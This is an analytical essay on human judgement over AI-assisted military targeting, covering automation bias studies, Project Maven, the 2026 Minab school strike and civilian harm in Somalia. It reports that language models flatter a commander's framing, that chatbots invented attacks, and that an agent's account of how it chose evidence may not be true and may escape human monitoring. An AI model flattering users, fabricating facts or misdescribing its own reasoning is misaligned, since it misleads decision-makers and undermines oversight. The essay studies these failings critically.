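Armed forces answer many worries about decision support systems by pointing out that a human still decides. This is reassuring only if the human exercises judgement rather than just approving the software's recommendation. In experiments, people sometimes follow wrong advice from software or ignore right advice. Future officers seem to follow wrong advice less often than other young people do. It is much less clear how well anyone can judge a recommendation when software has also chosen the evidence for it.

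### What judgement requires beyond approval

If software recommends bombing a house because a fighter lives there, an officer needs to know the evidence to judge the recommendation, such as a phone record linking the man to an armed group and footage of him at the address. A score of 91 out of 100 is not enough, because the officer can't learn from it what to check. The officer must also be able to doubt the evidence, which requires some knowledge of how the software fails and a source of information that doesn't depend on it.

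An officer's doubts about a recommendation are of little use without the time to check it and the authority to refuse it. The officer may have this authority formally but not in practice, for instance if superiors demand a certain number of targets a day. Software can help estimate how many people are in a house, but the officer still has to judge how many of their lives killing one fighter is worth, because military gain and lost lives can't be measured in the same unit.

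Approval is only the act that completes the process, such as a signature or a click. It can express a judgement, but an officer can also approve without knowing anything about the house. Officers can even approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies without trusting them, which Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College calls a serious problem (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*).

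Human judgement can be quick. An artillery officer who sees a tank in an empty desert may need only seconds to confirm what it is. Even good judgement can produce the wrong answer, so the case for keeping it depends on what people want it for. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic lists its purposes as safety, the ability to trace responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. Software that made fewer mistakes than people would be a reason to have less human judgement if safety were the only purpose, but not for someone who thinks that a human being should answer for every killing.

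American policy does not specify how much human judgement the use of force requires. Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that military leaders promise there will always be a human in the loop, but the phrase in the written policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". She thinks this wording implies something closer to supervision.

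### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow a system's advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or to miss something because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air defence batteries killed three people on friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents to a chain of human and technical failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because the organisation habitually relied on the automatic settings. Errors of omission leave less evidence. In the Kabul strike of 2021, analysts with no software to help them missed a child on the video. If a detector had also missed the child, they might have searched the picture even less carefully.

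Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a system's advice when it is right. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacker might.

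The crew may have distrusted the computer, but they were also fighting Iranian gunboats and feared an attack from the air, so they may instead have misread the data because of what they expected. Either way, correct information was available on the ship and the humans in charge did not act on it, so keeping humans in control is not a safeguard in itself.

Users cannot tell at the time whether they are about to accept bad advice or reject good advice. Suppose an analyst working alone identifies 80 per cent of objects correctly and the software identifies 90 per cent. An analyst who always follows the software will be right 90 per cent of the time, and one who overrides it at every disagreement will be right 80 per cent of the time. To do better than the software, the analyst has to work out which disagreements are the software's mistakes. Following good software is therefore sensible, but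 it gives the analyst little practice at catching those mistakes.

More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software gets 100 out of 1,000 target recommendations wrong, and alert reviewers catch 80 of the mistakes, so 20 get through. If a new version makes only 20 mistakes, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only four, 16 still get through. An 80% cut in the software's mistakes has then reduced the number that get through by only 20%.

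### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take an online survey, and 236 completed it. They compared these cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same survey in 2022, choosing people aged 25 or under who had attended university to match the cadets.

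Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by looking at the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with no time limit, each participant identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants answered and then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They could then keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

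The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

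The percentages in brackets are shares of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. The bottom row is a better measure of automation bias, because it covers only wrong advice and adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice results and attitudes to AI. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

The figures of about 45 per cent are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues read them as algorithm aversion, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept correct advice. Their text suggests that they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the 516 trials appear to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the software agreed, leaving nothing to change. AI advice came up in four of the nine equally likely versions of a round, so 236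 cadets with five easier rounds each should have received it about 524 times in all, which is close to 516.

An estimated 258 of the cadets' trials came with right advice, and the cadet switched in 29 of them. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the timed rounds, they were wrong at first in only about 59 of the 258 trials, and accepted the correction in roughly half of those. By the same calculation, the public, who got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, accepted about one in five corrections. Participants probably did worse under time pressure than in practice, so these estimates could be well off. But they suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at accepting right advice too, and that the 45 per cent greatly overstates how often people turned down a useful correction.

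Over all ten rounds, the cadets responded to how well tested they were told the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The matched public hardly reacted to either description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust is well calibrated. The cadets' behaviour is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the one described as still in testing. In a real headquarters, the assurance that software has passed its tests may come from the company that sells it.

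It is uncertain why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think that military training and West Point's teaching about AI probably helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but neither this knowledge nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets may instead have been better at recognising aircraft. The public's 52 per cent is close to what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to an answer. However, practice results did not predict the errors in the statistical model either, which counts against this explanation, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

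The study's findings are also risky to apply to a war. The participants were cadets, who are still students, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The samples were taken three years apart, and chatbots became widely used in between. A few seconds per picture is mild pressure compared with a night shift in a targeting cell, and nobody would die from a wrong answer. The design also could not detect errors of omission.

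Participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so they had their own opinion to compare with it. A targeter using Maven may instead see the yellow box before forming an opinion, which could make wrong advice harder to resist.

### Who relies on software most

The 702 members of the public came from the earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, who surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Their main finding was that people with a middling background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a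 subject are overconfident.

These percentages combine right and wrong advice, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale that runs to 1, so the estimate for the top of the scale is based on few people. If the pattern is real, a short introductory course could make soldiers rely on software more, and only longer training would make them more selective. However, the survey compared different people at one point in time and did not train anyone.

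Participants switched more often on the human's advice than on the AI's when the survey described both advisers as extensively tested, but more often on the AI's when it described both as still in testing. An armed force that fields an early version of a tool with a warning attached can't assume that the warning will make its staff cautious enough.

Research on serving officers has mostly examined their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In this kind of experiment, people assess imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko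 (2024) writes that service members generally question the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a major power.

This is evidence against the idea that soldiers are naively enthusiastic about AI. But officers who carefully compare imaginary systems in a classroom may stop examining recommendations after accepting 200 good ones in a row, and surveys of trust cannot show whether they would.

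### What happens in real headquarters

GZERO Media describes an artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". His experience fits the finding that people check software less as it becomes more dependable, but it is only one case.

Other users have been quick to reject software that did not work. Manson told Hendrix that the first Maven algorithms in Somalia assessed each frame of drone video separately, so the labels flickered on and off. The algorithms also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The advice was poor, so this was not algorithm aversion. Project Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work and began to adjust the display with them. They discussed, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or with a coloured blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Eventually an algorithm detected someone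 hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, and some sceptics changed their minds.

As the software improved, it took over more of the process. In 2023 and 2024, Manson found that the people developing Maven counted six points in a decision cycle at which a human had been involved. Computers were replacing the human at three of them, and at a fourth the human was becoming a supervisor, which left two where a person did the work much as before. A human still made the final decision to strike, but had fewer colleagues who had worked through the evidence themselves.

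Another problem is that language models tend to agree with the user. Manson said in a March 2026 interview on the radio programme Fresh Air that if a commander asks whether it would be a good idea to launch a missile, the model may support the idea because the wording of the question assumes an answer. The commander then seems to have a second opinion, but the model has only repeated the commander's own. Military advisers told her that built-in checks correct for this before the answer appears, partly by having the system argue against the question. She has not seen the checks do this, and people in the military complained to her about chatbots that had invented attacks.

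The pace of the Iran war raises the question of how long anyone had to look at each target. CSIS reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose that 20 reviewers, the size of the targeting cell in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, each worked a 12-hour shift and shared 1,000 targets among them:

20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes per target

If every target needed two reviewers, each of them would have about seven minutes.

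This sum does not measure real review time, because the number of reviewers comes from an exercise and staff had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, discusses how some targets were already on a list while others were "dynamic", meaning that they were moving or had not been chosen in advance. If 800 of the 1,000 had been on file and needed only a five-minute check, the reviewers would have had 52 minutes for each of the other 200. But a check of an old file has to be good enough to reveal that the file is out of date, which is an issue in the strike on a school in Minab.

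Target preparation may have been fast too. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he says, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, that is five minutes per target, assuming 12-hour days without a break. Sankar was promoting his company's product and did not explain what this person's work involved, so his claim is poor evidence of how carefully anyone checked the targets. An outsider would need the military's own records to find out, as with the disputed review times for Lavender.

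### Does human approval preserve human judgement?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A human approves every strike.
2. Whoever approves a strike has judged whether it is justified.
3. That person would have refused if the case for the strike had been bad.
4. The person's judgement covers the facts that determine who is attacked.

If all four are true, human judgement still governs the use of force, however much software takes part.

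The least controversial premise is that a human approves every strike. The US military says so, and Manson's reporting on Maven supports it.

A person can approve a target without judging it. The targeter who kept clicking "accept" approved each target with little idea why the software had flagged it. Manson told Bateman that it is therefore not enough to promise that "a human will always make the decision". She wants to know how short the decision became, and whether people second-guess the machine or themselves first.

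The West Point results suggest that most reviewers would refuse a bad recommendation if they could see the evidence and had already formed a view. They would be less reliable if they were tired, or if their superiors had made it clear that they wanted more targets. Manson told Hendrix that to show its vetting is adequate, the military would have to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources staff use to corroborate a target.

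Davidovic disputes the premise that the human's judgement covers the facts that matter. Her argument concerns agents based on language models, which plan their own steps, use other tools and keep a memory of earlier results. In one of her examples, a commander tells such an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks it to find out which one. The agent decides which sensors to consult and whether a patch of blue on three cameras matches the hostage's clothing. It also decides when it has enough evidence and whether to ask a human anything. The commander then sees an answer with some reasons and can accept or reject it.

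Davidovic compares this commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was somewhere else. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. The prosecutor signed the papers and may have reasoned perfectly well, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake. Davidovic's test is whether human judgement is a meaningful part of the explanation for what happened. She argues that a human's final decision about a target does not pass this test when an agent has selected and interpreted the data.

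Davidovic answers two other defences of human control. The first is that people exercised judgement when they designed and tested the agent. She replies that the agent breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals of its own and revises them using what it has stored in memory, so neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain the result. The second defence is that people can monitor the agent while it works. She thinks it processes too much for anyone to follow, so the monitoring would need another AI agent, and the humans would be judging that agent's performance instead of the evidence about the target.

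The prosecutor comparison may be too broad, because it could also apply to the human staff who have always decided which reports reach commanders. A commander in 2003 could not read every intercept any more than one in 2026 can. Davidovic could answer that the selection in 2003 was at least a human judgement, and that the commander could ask the analyst what was missing. An AI agent can also answer that question, but its answer may not describe how it really made the selection.

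Her conclusion applies only to agents that fuse data or manage a battle. She accepts that human control can reduce the risks of simpler software, such as object-recognition programs, and acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted the agents she describes. But simpler systems also limit what people see. A threshold hides some candidates, and a ranking determines which of the others staff have time to examine. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, praised Maven for replacing eight or nine systems with "a single visualization tool", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Consulting separate systems was slow, but it gave analysts a chance to notice when two of them disagreed.

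Software can also influence a decision without hiding anything. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), by the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl, argues that the law of armed conflict assumes an ideal human who reasons without bias and stays in control of the tools. She gives the example of software that identifies threats from the way people walk. It may flag a civilian with a disability whose gait was not in the training data. If the officer also finds the gait suspicious, nobody will notice the mistake.

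### Whether training and design are enough

Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful. They regard automation bias as mainly a matter of training and of how people work with machines, and they take their results to suggest that education can reduce it. They also cite design research that found the most effective methods make users critically assess the software's output and verify it independently. Simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They add that training individuals will not help if an armed force's procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants.

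A RUSI paper on trust in AI goes further and argues that too many people still do military tasks that technology does better and faster. On this view, armed forces should work out what humans can contribute that software cannot, instead of keeping them at every step. This is compatible with caring about judgement, because an officer who no longer copies coordinates between systems could spend the time asking why a building is on the target list. Whether officers get that time depends on how many more targets their commanders expect them to process.

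Integrated systems may also make decisions easier to examine. Some of Manson's interviewees said Maven could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data, so staff can trace each one. This partly answers Davidovic, since a commander who can open the original reports is better placed than the prosecutor who never learned of the video. But it helps only if the reports the software left out are also available and somebody has time to read them.

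Greipl doubts that such measures will be enough. She thinks that time limits and other rules that force people to engage with the output may reduce the risk, but that developers build assumptions into a system long before anyone uses it, when they decide what a threat looks like.

The West Point experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because its main results come from rounds in which participants could see for themselves whether the advice was right. In the harder rounds, one of the aircraft's three features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their measure of automation bias, since nobody could have checked the advice by looking. An officer who sees a fused record without the reports behind it is in much the same position as participants in those rounds, and the experiment provides no evidence that training would help in such cases.

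## Whether AI support has made strikes more accurate and less harmful to civilians

Armed forces that use decision support software, and the companies that sell it, often say that it protects civilians. Software can search more images than any staff could and compare an old target file with new evidence, so fewer bombs should fall on the wrong building. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The argument is reasonable, but there is very little public evidence that civilians have benefited. There is also less evidence that AI has caused harm than some headlines suggest, including those about the school in Minab, Iran, that missiles hit in February 2026.

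### More accurate strikes can still kill more civilians

Harm to civilians depends on the number of strikes as well as the error rate. If a force makes 1,000 strikes and 4 per cent hit the wrong target, it makes 40 mistakes. If new software halves the error rate to 2 per cent but lets the force make 5,000 strikes, the force makes 100 mistakes. To keep the number of mistakes at 40, the error rate would have to fall to 0.8 per cent.

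Strikes on the right target also kill civilians, and software that only prevents mistaken strikes would not prevent those deaths. Suppose a mistaken strike kills five civilians on average, and one in five correct strikes kills one. The smaller campaign would then kill 392 civilians and the larger one 1,480. In the larger campaign, two-thirds of the deaths would come from strikes that hit the intended target.

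If the force was going to make 5,000 strikes anyway, it would have made 200 mistakes at the old error rate, and the software would have prevented 100 of them. The effect on total mistakes therefore depends largely on whether the software adds strikes or only improves ones that would have happened without it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. But armed forces buy targeting software partly so that they can strike more targets, while few people would buy a safer car in order to make five times as many journeys. Albergotti does warn that automation could make deadly errors at scale.

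A higher volume of targets can also raise the error rate. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* points out that cutting the time to identify a target from a year to a month leaves fewer chances to verify it. The military has not published its actual error rate, but even a rate of 1 per cent across the 13,000 targets of the Iran war would mean 130 mistaken strikes.

### What recognition scores leave out

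Reports from 2024 put Maven's score for recognising tanks in good weather at about 60 per cent, against about 84 per cent for human analysts. According to Bot Mutiny's account of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. All these scores are out of date and a poor guide to what Maven can recognise today.

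Software that found only 60 per cent of tanks could still have helped an analyst who found 84 per cent. If the two had missed tanks independently, together they would have missed only about 6 per cent (0.40 × 0.16). In practice they would have missed more, because both would often have missed the same tanks, such as those under camouflage. But the share of tanks that software finds doesn't measure how often it labels a bus as a tank, which is the more dangerous error for civilians.

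A correct detection can also endanger civilians. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Manson's book to report that Maven detected a vehicle the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

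If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat, which detection alone could not establish. Had Maven also missed it, the three men might well have got home. Better detection protects soldiers when a vehicle is hostile, but it puts more civilians at risk if commanders are quick to assume that anything the software finds near a raid is hostile. According to Inside Story's review of Manson's book, the people who built Maven were mainly trying to prevent soldiers' deaths and do not seem to have paid much attention to civilian casualties.

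### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day. Bombs started falling on Tehran at about 9:40. According to a reconstruction by AP, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in the south-east, decided to send the children home and began phoning parents. Many children were still waiting when the first missile hit. An injured teacher said that it hit at about 11:16 and that a second missile followed less than a minute later (Airwars, 2026). A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal had moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too.

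The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, a top US target, and had once been part of the navy's base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the school had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls, and the watchtowers were gone. In March the newspaper reported that a US military investigation had reached the preliminary finding that the United States had hit the school by mistake. President Trump has repeatedly cast doubt on this, although he conceded in July that old intelligence might have been the cause.

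The published death tolls differ, partly because early reports were confused and many bodies were hard to identify.

| Source | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, cited by The New York Times in March | At least 175 | Most |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, in April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October assessment | 157 named, possibly up to 168 | 123 |

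Much of the confusion comes from the number 168. AP reports it as state media's figure for all the dead, while CNN reports it as the number of children killed, in addition to 14 adults. The prosecutor said investigators had revised an earlier total of 168 down to 156, which suggests that 168 was originally a total. Airwars has the most reliable count because it identified victims by name and looked for sources independent of the government. It found independent sources for 152 of the prosecutor's 156 victims. All the children it identified were 13 or younger.

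The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an American analyst noticed the site had changed and wrote a remark about it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the remark never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database. US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

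The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to type in updates by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described it as "unable to meet current needs". Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, so MIDB is still the authoritative source for target lists and for no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. The Defense Intelligence Agency sent US Central Command outdated data that coded the building as a military target, and officers there used it to work out the coordinates for the strike.

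The New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war and that staff then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have asked about the school. A programme launched in 2022 to reduce civilian harm called for planners to map where civilians were in real time before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the teams doing this work were cut by 90 per cent. At Central Command the team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site.

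It is uncertain whether a full team would have saved the school. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that the cuts had stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, but that staff already knew the lists were out of date while he was there. The school would have been safe only if somebody had added it to the lists. Still, people assigned to look for civilians near a target are more likely to check a map of local schools than people preparing a strike list.

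Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders all reviewed the target, and investigators reportedly found that confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. But the reviewers all read the same wrong record, so their agreement added very little evidence that the label was correct.

### Three explanations for the mistake

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. They said analysts had compiled the target list over many years, overlooked small changes in satellite images, and missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school just by scanning Iranian business listings. Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in much more information than a human-led system. Officials told The New York Times that investigators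 had considered whether AI was to blame, but that ordinary human error was the more likely cause.

In July, CNN reported that the military had received warnings that its intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen's follow-up article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, restates the finding that senior commanders bypassed these warnings, which appeared in important databases. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to provide targets quickly at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and prompted users to verify the old intelligence again.

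Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, added a third explanation. According to the Hindustan Times, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI and had expected Maven in particular to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This would be automation bias. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

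Each explanation predicts something different about the Pentagon's records, which are still secret because the department has not released its report.

| Explanation | What the records should contain if it is right | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts failed to update the database | The wrong label, entered long before Maven handled the target | Why nobody checked such an old entry before the strike |
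| Commanders bypassed warnings to save time | An alert that covered this target, and a decision to go ahead | Why earlier reviews, with no war to hurry them, also missed the school |
| Staff trusted Maven to find stale data | Checks that staff skipped because they expected an alert | Whether they would have found the school by hand |

The evidence is strongest for the database failure, which several news organisations reported and the satellite images support. This explanation is compatible with the other two, because a wrong entry has no effect until somebody acts on it. The analysts made the original mistake, and later reviewers and commanders missed or passed up chances to correct it.

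The accounts of the warnings and of misplaced trust in Maven are harder to reconcile. If the targeting platform was showing alerts about old data, it is strange that staff who relied on software to flag old data saw none. The alerts may have appeared in a different program from the one staff were watching, or covered so many targets that nobody treated them as information about this one. Common Dreams relays CNN's description of messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted", which sounds like a warning about the whole list. It could also be that senior commanders overrode a general warning while junior staff assumed that Maven would catch any specific problem.

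High confidence in the label is also some evidence that commanders did not know the data were old, though a commander can know that a list contains old entries and still be confident about a building next to a real naval base.

Albergotti concludes that AI would probably have avoided the error, and a program that compared new satellite images with old ones, or looked up the address online, might well have found the school. But Maven was apparently not doing that job in February 2026, and Palantir says the job was not its responsibility. After the strike, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag what human reviewers had missed. That suggests such a check was feasible and that Maven did not have an adequate one before, but it doesn't show that anyone at Central Command had been relying on one.

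No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Even if those reports are accurate, nobody has shown that the school was one of those targets. Albergotti's interviews suggest that the military would have put the compound on a target list long before the war. Staff used Maven to prioritise targets, so it may have helped to rank the compound, but the public accounts do not include the ranking.

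AI may have contributed less directly, by letting Central Command prepare so many targets so quickly. With slower tools, it would have had to start with a shorter list or take more time. A shorter list might not have saved the school, because Iran's navy was a priority and the base next door would probably have stayed on the list. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to get new pictures or connect the databases, since reviewers had already missed the change in peacetime. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field for two decades, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

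### Somalia before and after Maven

One disaster cannot show whether strikes as a whole became more or less harmful. Shabibi tried to answer that question for Somalia, where Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes since 2007. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the article on the Airwars website, reports that Maven's algorithms arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017 and compares the two years before that month with the two years after it.

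| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

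The rise in deaths per strike may not mean much, because it is based on few cases. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the proportion could easily have changed this much by chance. A single strike on a crowded place can also change the average number of deaths considerably.

The main difficulty in blaming Maven is that American rules also changed. In March 2017, nine months before the algorithms arrived, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". That removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The Intercept (2019) quotes Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had commanded US special operations in Africa, as saying that the burden of proof about who could be targeted "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain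 of command approve strikes, and contractors took on a larger role. These changes could increase both the number of strikes and the number of civilian deaths per strike, even without AI.

The rule change also fell inside the earlier period, so about nine of that period's 24 months had the looser rules but no Maven. Comparing those nine months with the months just after December 2017 would be more informative. If strikes and deaths had already jumped by the autumn of 2017, Maven could not have caused the jump.

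Figures for a longer period suggest that policy determines how often the United States strikes Somalia. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years as president, 219 in Trump's first four, 51 in Joe Biden's four, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Maven became much more capable under Biden, yet strikes fell by about three-quarters, so the presence of AI did not force the total up. It could still have affected individual strikes.

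By Manson's account, analysts in Somalia soon stopped using Maven's early algorithms, so Maven may also have played little part in the first strikes after it arrived. The software later improved, and the military doesn't disclose which strikes it supported. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile wars, which may help explain why the Pentagon tried immature software there.

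The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* calls the Airwars data an important source, but warns that it can be hard to tell who carried out a strike because several foreign forces are active in Somalia. The US military's own figures may also be unreliable. The Intercept (2020) reports that, according to experts, looser targeting standards may have led the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. The official count of civilian deaths could therefore fall just because the military had broadened its definition of a combatant.

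Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the data support that conclusion. The data do not show that AI caused the additional deaths, although a reader could easily infer this from the headline. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and Maven could even have prevented some deaths while the new rules caused many more.

Better data would require armed forces to record when they use AI, which they do not seem to do reliably. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, the chief technology officer of Central Command said Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had publicly acknowledged such use in individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.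 But when The Independent and Airwars investigated his death for *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command said it "did not know" whether it had used AI in those strikes. If the military cannot say which strikes involved AI, it cannot compare them with the others, so it has no good basis for claiming the software reduces harm.

### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

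The most detailed case that AI could protect civilians comes from CNA, an American research organisation that has long studied civilian casualties for the US military. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) covers the ways military operations have killed civilians and which of them existing techniques could address. CNA's researchers had examined thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out how civilians were harmed.

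One such mechanism is misassociation, attaching correct information to the wrong person or place. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* gives the example of a pilot who wrongly linked information about a threat to a location with civilians and friendly forces, and attacked it. The 2021 Kabul strike, in which analysts followed the wrong white Corolla, was probably similar. Software could compare the pilot's aim point with the reported position of the threat and raise an alert if they are too far apart. This requires only coordinates and a map of friendly positions, not a judgement about who is a fighter.

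A check for out-of-date targets would have been more useful in Minab. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets are no longer military, and software that compares each target's file with recent images and public maps flags 90 per cent of the outdated files and 5 per cent of the correct ones. It would flag 67 files, 18 of them outdated. If each takes an analyst an hour, a team of 20 could examine them all in less than four hours.

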